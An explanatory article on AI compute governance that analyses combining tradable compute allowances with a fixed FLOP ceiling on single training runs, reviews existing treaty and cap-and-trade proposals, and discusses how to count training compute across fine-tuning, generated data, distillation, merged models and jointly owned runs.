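# Fixed limits on single AI training runs combined with tradable compute allowances

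## Compute, training runs and how allowance trading works

One possible way to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI) internationally is to combine tradable compute allowances with a ceiling on single training runs. Governments would agree on a total amount of computation for a period, such as a year, and divide it into allowances that states or firms could buy and sell. They would also cap the size of any single training run, which is the computation that produces or changes an AI model. A firm that bought more allowances could carry out more runs or serve more customers, but each of its runs would be subject to the same size limit as everyone else's.

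Holders are the states and firms that own allowances. A holder's aggregate allowance is the total compute it may use in the period for all purposes the scheme covers. The run ceiling is the most compute a single training run may use, and holders cannot buy, sell, pool or save it. Tradable allowances come from pollution control, where governments have used them for decades. The argument for trading is much the same for compute as for carbon, but the argument for a separate ceiling starts from a difference between the two.

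### What compute is and where it goes

"Compute" can mean the machines or the amount of calculation they do. The allowances discussed here count calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A hundred thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. Half as many chips reach the same total in two hundred days, so a limit set in FLOP treats the two runs alike.

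An allowance system needs a quantity that an authority can count and withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute suits this purpose better than the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, and large-scale training takes thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity. The paper also lists concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

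AI developers use compute mainly for experiments, final training runs and running finished models. Experiments test new algorithms and data, usually at a smaller scale. In the final training run, the model learns from a very large body of text, images or other data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per request than training, but a popular model may answer hundreds of millions of people. Inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training over a model's life, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

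Outsiders have little reliable information on how the leading developers divide their compute, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish audited figures. Their sample disclosure, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, gives 64% to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and the rest to misuse monitoring, other research and idle machines. The 64% covers experiments, data generation and internal use of models as well as training, so a single final run might account for only a modest part of it. A run ceiling constrains only training runs large enough to reach it, so the aggregate allowance has to limit all other compute use.

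Training compute for notable and frontier models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its Llama 3.1 405B model in July 2024. When a developer doesn't publish a figure, outsiders have to estimate it from the chips, time and money involved. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of such estimates, had estimated by 2024 that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2025 it estimated that Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

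There are no comparable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The podcast host Rob Wiblin wants Congress to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under oath, among other questions, how much compute they are putting into their current models. Extrapolating from the Grok 4 figure at the old growth rate gives runs of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP or a little more by mid-2026, but shortages of chips or money may have slowed growth. It is therefore hard to say how much compute a frontier-scale run (one about as large as the largest under way at the time) uses, which makes it harder to set a ceiling in FLOP.

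### How cap-and-trade works

Under cap-and-trade, an authority sets a cap on the total amount of something that participants may emit or use. It then issues allowances that add up to the cap, either free or at auction, and holders may trade them. At the end of each period, each holder hands in one allowance for every unit it has emitted or used and pays a penalty if it falls short.

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a gas a year. The authority caps their combined emissions at 120 tonnes and gives each factory 60 one-tonne allowances, so each must cut 40 tonnes unless it buys allowances from the other. Each additional tonne costs more to cut: after a cut of *x* tonnes, the next tonne costs factory A about *x* dollars and factory B about 3*x* dollars. At 40 tonnes, one more tonne costs A $40 and B $120. If B pays A $80 for an allowance, B saves $120 of cutting and A does an extra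 $40 of cutting, so each is $40 better off. Both can gain from further trades until A has cut 60 tonnes and B has cut 20. Another tonne would then cost either of them $60, which is also the price of an allowance.

| | Cut by A | Cut by B | Next tonne costs A | Next tonne costs B | Total cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 40 t | 40 t | $40 | $120 | $3,200 |
| With trading | 60 t | 20 t | $60 | $60 | $2,400 |

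Total emissions are 120 tonnes with or without trading. The $800 saving is the gain from trade, the extra value created when allowances move to those who value them most. At a price of $60, A earns $1,200 by selling its 20 spare allowances and ends up $200 better off than it would without trading, while B ends up $600 better off.

The same reasoning applies to any number of holders and to goods other than clean air. Suppose holder *i* gets value *Vᵢ(qᵢ)* from *qᵢ* units, and the total number of units is fixed at *Q*. If each further unit is worth less to a holder than the one before, total value is greatest when the value of one more unit, *Vᵢ′(qᵢ)*, is the same for every holder that uses any. If it were higher for one holder than for another, moving a unit to the first from the second would add value. Economists call this the equimarginal principle. A market can reach that point even if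 the authority doesn't know any holder's *V*, because each holder buys while another unit is worth more to it than the price and sells while it is worth less.

A laboratory with a promising model for drug discovery might buy FLOP allowances from a company that would otherwise use them for something trivial. If trading costs little and no holder is large enough to move the price, the initial division of allowances would determine who gets paid but have little effect on who uses the compute. The second condition seems doubtful, since a handful of companies would probably do much of the buying.

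### Why it matters who buys

Carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the atmosphere, so a tonne from either factory does the same damage. If the gas in the example is carbon dioxide, the authority has no climate reason to care that B now emits 80 tonnes and A only 40.

Trading can concentrate compute in a single training run. Suppose the world total for a year is capped at 10²⁸ FLOP. Holders might spend it on a hundred runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or one buyer might acquire all of it for a single run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. Both outcomes stay within the cap, but a hundred moderate-sized models together are not equivalent to one very large one. This is because a model's prediction errors shrink as its developers increase compute, data and the number of adjustable values in the model, a measured pattern described by scaling laws.

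Models may gain particular abilities more abruptly than their errors shrink. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During its development, models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then the scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The article replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If the jumps matter in practice, a regulator cannot safely judge a run of unprecedented size by the results of smaller ones.

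FLOP are still a rough guide to danger. According to estimates in the same article, better algorithms contributed the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months, so a run of the same size produced a stronger model each year. This progress makes a fixed limit less effective over time, but it does not make compute mix evenly.

The closest standard case in environmental economics is the hot spot, a place where trading lets local pollution build up. Soot, mercury and sulphur dioxide do much of their harm near the chimney. In the example, trading raises factory B's emissions from 60 tonnes to 80 and cuts factory A's from 60 to 40, while the total stays at 120. A town beside B would get a third more pollution from the factory, while a town beside A would get a third less. Trading can therefore relieve a hot spot as well as create one, and the cap does not determine which happens.

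Economists express this with a coefficient *tᵢⱼ* for the effect at place *j* of one tonne from source *i*. If source *i* emits *eᵢ*, pollution at *j* is the sum of *tᵢⱼeᵢ* over all sources. For a gas that mixes evenly, every coefficient is equal and only total emissions count. For a local pollutant, a trade that moves one tonne of emissions from source *i* to source *k* changes pollution at *j* by *tₖⱼ* − *tᵢⱼ*. A regulator can respond by limiting each source separately on top of the tradable total, or by setting a trading ratio that makes buyers in bad locations hand over more than one allowance per tonne. A run ceiling resembles the separate limit, and the extra charge on certain buyers resembles the trading ratio.

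Compute looks like a harder problem than pollution. A factory's location is usually settled before its owner trades allowances, and the owner gains nothing from dirty air in the town. A buyer of compute allowances chooses how much compute to put into a single run, and may be buying them specifically for one enormous run. The equimarginal argument also depends on each further unit being worth less than the last. If a model slightly better than its rivals wins most of the market, extra compute in a single run could be worth more to the leading developer than to anyone else, and ordinary trading would move allowances to that developer. The effect of concentrating compute also lasts beyond the allowance period, because the trained model remains in use and its owner can copy it.

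### The position in December 2026

No law or treaty in force appears to cap the size of a training run or the total compute of a country or firm. Legislation does use compute thresholds, but to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which its developer must then assess and report on. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny.

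The best-known slowdown proposals of autumn 2026 are based on what models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for American legislation on 30 November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down. Under his fifth principle, the law could either limit the compute that companies devote to expanding capabilities, or block the training and deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without adequate safety measures. He favours the second, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and prefers caps on compute for AI research, like those Larsen and Dean have drafted. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill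 that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by its capabilities and sets no limit in FLOP.

Neither plan would easily become law. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the Congress elected in November 2026. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin does not yet see that much support for rules strong enough to slow frontier AI development.

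## How the two limits fit together, and which proposals use them

The combined design comes down to two inequalities. Let *A* be the compute, in FLOP, that all holders together may use in a year. An authority divides *A* among them and gives holder *i* the amount *aᵢ*. Holder *i* then buys or sells allowances, and *zᵢ* stands for its purchases minus its sales. Since every purchase is somebody else's sale, the *zᵢ* add up to zero. If holder *i* uses *uᵢ* over the year, the limit on total use is

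*uᵢ* ≤ *aᵢ* + *zᵢ* for every holder, so that *u₁* + *u₂* + … + *uₙ* ≤ *A*.

The run ceiling applies to each training run on its own. If *r* is the size of any run by any holder, then

*r* ≤ *R*.

Trading changes *zᵢ*, and with it the holder's share of *A*. It has no effect on *R*.

Suppose *A* is 10²⁸ FLOP and *R* is 10²⁶ FLOP. Holders X and Y each start with allowances for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and holder Z starts with 2 × 10²⁷. X then buys half of Y's allowances.

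| Holder | Allowance before the trade | Allowance after the trade | Most full-size runs after the trade | Largest run with the ceiling | Largest run without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 60 | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Y | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 20 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Z | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 20 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

X can now do three times as many runs as Y, but none can be larger than Y's. In practice, all three would spend much of their compute on experiments and inference, so they could do fewer runs.

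A small holder's aggregate allowance may limit its training runs before the ceiling does, because its largest possible run is the smaller of *R* and *aᵢ* + *zᵢ*. A group of universities with an allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could buy another 8 × 10²⁵ and train a model at the ceiling. Trading can therefore help small holders reach *R*, but no holder can use it to exceed *R*.

The authority may still revise *R* for everyone as technology changes. The ceiling is "fixed" only in the sense that trading doesn't move it.

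*A* also has to be a fixed total, and some ways of handing out allowances would undermine that. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two methods that carbon markets use to give allowances away. Under grandfathering, a company with past emissions *Hᵢ* receives *γHᵢ*, where *γ* is a fraction that shrinks over time. Applied to compute, a company that had used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would receive 1.8 × 10²⁷ if *γ* were 0.9. Benchmarking ties allowances to output. A steelmaker receives a set number per tonne of steel, and the authority doesn't limit the tonnes. If an AI company received allowances per request answered, it could double its allowances by doubling its traffic, so the total across all companies would have no fixed limit. The two-part design therefore needs grandfathering, an auction or some other method that divides up *A*.

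### Limits that resemble a run ceiling

A holding limit is a maximum on the allowances one holder may own. With *A* at 10²⁸ and a holding limit of 2 × 10²⁷, at least five holders would have to take part to use the whole total. Each could still use its whole allowance for one run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twenty times the *R* in the example. With a run ceiling and no holding limit, one company could buy up all the allowances and do a hundred runs of 10²⁶. A government would want the holding limit if it feared monopoly and the run ceiling if it feared models of unprecedented size, and a scheme could include both.

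Limiting the size of a computing cluster restricts how fast a developer can train, but not for how long. The hundred thousand chips in the earlier example, which perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year. A patient developer could therefore exceed any limit on total FLOP with a cluster of permitted size, unless the rules also limited the length of a run. Inspectors may still find chips easier to count than operations.

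The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers duties but does not prohibit any training run. The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, since withdrawn, likewise attached requirements to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the American one. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would prohibit all of the 45 to 148 models forecast to exceed that level.

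A ceiling on measured capability, the kind of limit Amodei favours, applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. A fixed compute ceiling, by contrast, allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the estimate cited earlier, then after three years a run at *R* produces what a run of 16*R* would have produced at the start. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to cut *R* to a sixteenth of its original level. The compute ceiling might even speed up algorithmic progress. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls on chips pushed DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, towards more efficient methods, and a run ceiling would give every leading developer a similar incentive.

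Capability ceilings avoid this drift but depend on tests. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts, but learns what the model can do only during or after training. If abilities sometimes appear abruptly, a run could pass a capability ceiling before anyone noticed. A regulator might therefore use a FLOP limit as a backstop to the tests.

### Why one limit cannot do both jobs

If the authority caps only total use, a single run can be as large as *A*. To rule out runs above 10²⁶ FLOP this way, it would have to cap the whole world's use at 10²⁶ FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average ChatGPT query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI processes roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, OpenAI alone would use up the total in fifty days, leaving nothing for anyone else to train or run models. Their estimate is rough, and queries to newer models probably take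 more compute, which would exhaust the total sooner.

A run ceiling on its own, by contrast, leaves total compute unlimited. If a hundred companies each carried out ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would use 10²⁹ FLOP in all, not counting inference and experiments. The total affects electricity demand and how many copies of a model can work at once. It also affects how many experiments researchers can run to find better algorithms. Unlimited experiments would make each run at *R* more powerful, so a government that wanted only the run ceiling might still need some limit on the total to keep the ceiling effective.

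Under a rule named after the economist Jan Tinbergen, a government with two independent targets needs at least two independent instruments. Total compute and the size of the largest run are independent over a wide range, because either can change while the other stays the same.

A single market could discourage large runs without a separate ceiling by requiring more allowances per FLOP for them. Suppose any run of *r* FLOP above 10²⁶ requires *r*²/10²⁶ allowances. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then require 4 × 10²⁶ allowances, and a run of 10²⁷ would require 10²⁸, the entire world total in the example. This lowers the largest possible run from 10²⁸ FLOP to 10²⁷, but a sufficiently rich buyer could still buy all the allowances and carry out that run. Requiring infinitely many allowances for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP would prevent this, but it would be equivalent to a run ceiling.

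The argument for two limits depends on both total compute and the size of the largest run being important. If the harm from compute were proportional only to the total, as it is with carbon dioxide, a limit on single runs would reduce the gains from trade without reducing harm. If all the danger came from the largest models, a government could prohibit runs above a certain size and would not need an allowance market. Limiting single runs makes enforcement harder. An authority can estimate an upper bound on total compute from the number of chips and the electricity they draw, but to tell one large run from many small ones, it has to know what the chips are doing.

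### Run limits without trading

The most detailed draft for a run limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller runs freely.

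The proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below current practice. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times higher, and DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) would also have exceeded the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Negotiators could change the ceiling, and so could the parties once the agreement was in force. The draft also prohibits some research on algorithms, since better methods would let developers do more with the same compute.

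To verify the ban, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, including whether they are training new models or running existing ones. People could keep using current AI applications. The plan has no market in compute. Such a market would serve little purpose under a halt, because leading developers would pay most for permission to train larger models, which a halt would not allow.

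Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier agreement of the same type, described in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Its main provision is a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold, which in the notation used here is a limit on *R*, with no *A*. The title can mislead because "global compute cap" suggests a limit on the world's total. The forum post that introduced the draft included a request for follow-up work to strengthen the treaty and describe the compute limits in more detail.

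Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues on a "Compute Pause Button", both from 2025, would also restrict computing power to keep developers from training dangerously powerful systems, but neither relies on tradable allowances.

### Trading without a run ceiling

In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which applies the carbon-market model to training. Christoph proposes that a regulator use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. The regulator would then cap the compute available for those runs in a given period and let developers trade permits for it.

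The permits are risk-weighted, which makes the weights a kind of trading ratio. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards, and the regulator uses their findings to set a multiplier *m*, so that a run of *r* FLOP requires *mr* permits. Christoph gives no values for *m*, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would, for example, need permits for 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8 and for 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier would give developers a financial reason to invest in security and testing.

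Weighting the permits also means that the cap no longer fixes total FLOP. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, their high-stakes runs could add up to 1.25 times the nominal cap. A developer with a low multiplier could also do a larger run than a rival with the same number of permits, whereas a run ceiling would limit both to the same size. That could be an advantage if the evaluations are good, but if they miss a problem, a developer would need fewer permits to do a large, unsafe run.

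Christoph objects to the concentration of frontier development in a handful of firms, but his proposal sets no maximum for a single run, so one developer could buy most of the permits and use them all on one run. To counter concentration, he would spend the revenue from permit auctions on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. He also foresees developers splitting their work to stay below the high-stakes threshold. If they succeeded, his cap would not cover that compute. In the two-part design, splitting might get a developer around *R*, but the pieces would still use up allowances because *A* covers small runs too.

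Bornstein and Bedi instead want to cut emissions from AI and help academics and small companies compete. Their cap-and-trade system would reduce the computation that companies use to run models for customers. A company that answers requests efficiently would have spare allowances to sell. Small, efficient firms would earn income this way, but their buyers would gain the right to use more compute. The scheme covers only the running of models, so it would not limit the size of training runs. Yet part of their case for intervening is that a few companies with the most compute are likely to be the first to develop AI as generally capable as people. Those companies' lead in scale matters most directly in training.

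### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A comes closer to a two-part design than any of the proposals above. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and three co-authors recommend it in *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which companies would otherwise have built in 2030. Governments make all AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project does not predict that the plan will happen.

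The plan includes a ceiling on AI capability that rises over time. The countries in the agreement, called the Consortium, let AI improve slowly until about 2035, when it matches top human experts at almost all tasks, and then allow almost no further increase for several years. They enforce the ceiling partly by banning particular ways of training. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage saying that a training practice becomes illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining clout, generally agree that it is unsafe. The essay criticizes such a deal for mainly giving powerful states better information with which to force their will on others. With a fixed FLOP limit, governments would still have to bargain over the number, but they would have less to bargain over after signing.

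The other part is a cap-and-trade system for hardware. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review on the website LessWrong, quotes the main figures. The Consortium countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They let production of robots and compute grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. Demand exceeds supply by so much that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

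Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, give a slower rate for compute, one doubling a year. The two rates may apply to different periods. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of letting compute grow so much while software does not improve, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the count starts in 2030, compute grows between four- and fivefold a year until 2033 and a little under twofold a year from then until 2040.

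These permits cover chips, whereas the allowances in the two-part design cover computation. A chip that stands idle half the year still needs a permit, so a cap on chips sets only an upper bound on FLOP. That bound is so high that it does almost nothing to limit single runs, and the plan relies on its other rules for that. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 5 billion of them perform 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP in a hundred days. One per cent of them, working together for the same time, could carry out a run about 350 times as large as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

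Consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, fall outside the main scheme at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of these chips were on track to roughly double, the plan would extend cap-and-trade to them, have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI, or do both. Otherwise someone might collect enough of them to train a large model without anyone noticing.

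Who receives the permits matters a great deal at these prices. If each robot needs one, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion. The plan uses the proceeds to pay each American a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, or around $15 trillion for about 340 million people. The review quoted above predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China has more robots, so the United States would object to caps based on existing numbers, while a limit per person would shrink China's lead. The reviewer knows of no obvious compromise.

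It is unclear whether permits could be sold across borders, because the caps are national and the passage with the figures contains no rule about sales between countries. One argument for keeping permits within each country is that the deal's stability depends partly on the ability of the United States and China to destroy each other's compute if it breaks down, and large sales of chip permits from one to the other could upset that balance. But if permits can't cross borders, trading equalises the value of an additional chip only among firms in the same country, and the gains from moving compute between countries are lost.

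The plan does not seem to rely mainly on a FLOP ceiling for training runs either. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, suggests writing a version that limits capability mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms. He thinks this version would be easier to enforce and would partly answer the worry about compute growth. His suggestion implies that the published plan mainly restricts algorithms, though it could still limit run size as a secondary measure.

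| Proposal | Limit on a single run | Limit on the total | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | No |
| Miotti | Ban above a compute threshold | None | No |
| Christoph | None | Risk-weighted compute for high-stakes training | Yes |
| Bornstein and Bedi | None | Compute for running models | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Rising ceiling on capability; FLOP limit unclear | Chips and robots, by country | Yes; unclear across borders |

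None of these proposals clearly combines compute allowances tradable between states with a fixed FLOP ceiling on every run, although a less prominent proposal may. The two limits have different supporters. Supporters of a run limit mostly want to stop frontier development, so they have little use for a market that moves compute to whoever can do the most with it. Christoph's proposal and Bornstein and Bedi's are based on carbon markets, which work without a limit on each factory.

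## What counts as one training run

Developers usually train a model in several stages. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. The developer may then have the model generate practice material, train it further on the best of that material, and train it again six months later. A limit on single runs has little force until the authority decides which of these stages count as one run. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later improvements.

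Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the *R* in the earlier examples. A developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable values) on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6*PD* FLOP for *P* parameters and *D* tokens, so pretraining uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model then generates 20 trillion tokens of solutions to practice problems. Generating a token takes about 2*P* FLOP, so this adds 4 × 10²⁴. The developer keeps the best quarter of the solutions and trains the model on those 5 trillion tokens, which uses another 3 × 10²⁴.

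| What the authority counts | Total | Within a ceiling of 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Pretraining and later training | 9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Both, plus generating the solutions that the developer kept | 10²⁵ | Yes, just |
| Both, plus generating all the solutions | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No |

The model is the same in every row, and only the accounting rule decides whether it is legal.

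### Later training

If each stage counted as a separate run, the ceiling would limit only how fast a model's total training could grow. A developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model this year, another 10²⁵ to train the same weights (the parameter values the model has learned) next year, and so on. An authority can prevent this by adding up all the compute ever used to train a set of weights.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on measuring compute against the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP similarly count the large pretraining run and any later development by the same company as part of the same model, even after release. SB 53, a 2025 California law that imposes transparency duties on frontier developers, also counts compute cumulatively. It adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of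 data), reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

Counting is harder when a second company trains the model further. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The example model's original total under these guidelines is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if its practice solutions are private, so the threshold would be about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a distinct covered model. These tests work for deciding which company owes duties to a regulator. Under a run ceiling, however, the count has to follow the weights when they change hands,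 so that the second company can't start again from zero.

Under cumulative counting, a developer that trained a model right up to the ceiling could never update it, even to remove a dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to reserve part of *R* for repairs, or the authority would have to exempt small updates it had checked. Scher and colleagues would let their coalition's technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities it considers safe.

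The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Anyone can download the weights of many such models, so the coalition couldn't stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. The draft does not expressly add together successive runs on the same model, so a developer might stay under the limit on each run but exceed it in total. However, inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse.

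*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues for counting only pretraining. Scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and fine-tuning used little compute by comparison. Fine-tuning compute was also impractical to measure, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and often work on models that other companies made. Swift, a small robotics model, was already an exception, since its developers used about twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining. Leading developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which weakens the argument that the later stages use little compute. Counting only pretraining would also encourage developers to shorten that stage and lengthen the later ones.

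In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Generating the attempts can take more compute than adjusting the weights. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, it spends 20*P* FLOP on generation and 6*P* on training for every token it trains on. A rule that counted only the training compute would miss 77% of the total.

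For models below the systemic-risk level, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. To find out whether a model has reached that level, developers should generally include all compute that contributes to its capabilities. They may leave out compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the model's attempts.

### Generated data, distillation and merged models

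The European Commission also counts compute spent on generating training data, including data the developer throws away. If a model produces 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Failed experiments in data generation do not count, and neither does research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

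Publicly accessible generated data is also exempt, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. In the example, the developer would have to count the full 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it kept the solutions private, which would put the model over the ceiling. If it published them, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the ceiling. The exemption is sensible for a reporting duty, because a company that collects text from the web can't find out how much compute went into producing it. It suits a ceiling less well, since publishing the solutions doesn't make a model trained on them less capable.

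Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose training the teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP, generating its outputs takes 10²⁴, and training the student on them takes 2 × 10²⁴. The European guidelines leave out the teacher's training, so the student's total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the outputs are private. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

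Leaving the teacher model's compute out of the student's total does little harm if every teacher was trained within the ceiling and students rarely surpass their teachers. But teachers trained before the scheme began may have used far more compute than the ceiling allows. A developer could also train ten specialised teachers at the ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and distil them into one student, which would draw on 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

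The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. A limit on single training runs could use a rule like the original distillation rule to cover models distilled from very large ones, without adding the larger model's compute to every distilled model's total.

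The strictest rule would count every computation in a model's history, including the compute behind any earlier model it was built from, the models that wrote its training data, the models that wrote theirs, and so on. The rule would need a starting date, because the web already contains a lot of AI-generated text and nobody can trace the compute behind all of it. Developers could use data and weights that provably existed before that date without counting the compute that produced them. Even then, the rule would require records from companies that had never intended to help train a model.

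Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the merger. If two models share a base trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each received another 1.5 × 10²⁴, adding their totals gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, but counting the shared base once gives 9 × 10²⁴. The second figure better reflects the training behind the merged model, and it falls below a ceiling of 10²⁵.

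An authority would need to keep separate accounts for the aggregate allowance and the run ceiling. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a base model and another 10²⁴ on each of three versions of it, it should hand in allowances for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it trained the base only once. For the run ceiling, each version would count as 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because each total includes the base. The same method would let an authority count a teacher model's compute towards many student models without requiring allowances for it twice.

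### Runs with several owners

Suppose holder *i* contributes *cᵢⱼ* FLOP to run *j*. If the ceiling limited each holder's contribution, so that *cᵢⱼ* ≤ *R*, then *n* holders working together could carry out a run of *nR*. With the earlier figures of 10²⁸ for the world total and 10²⁶ for *R*, a hundred holders could put all the world's permitted compute into one run while each stayed within its own limit. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the sum of contributions:

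*c₁ⱼ* + *c₂ⱼ* + … + *cₙⱼ* ≤ *R* for every run *j*.

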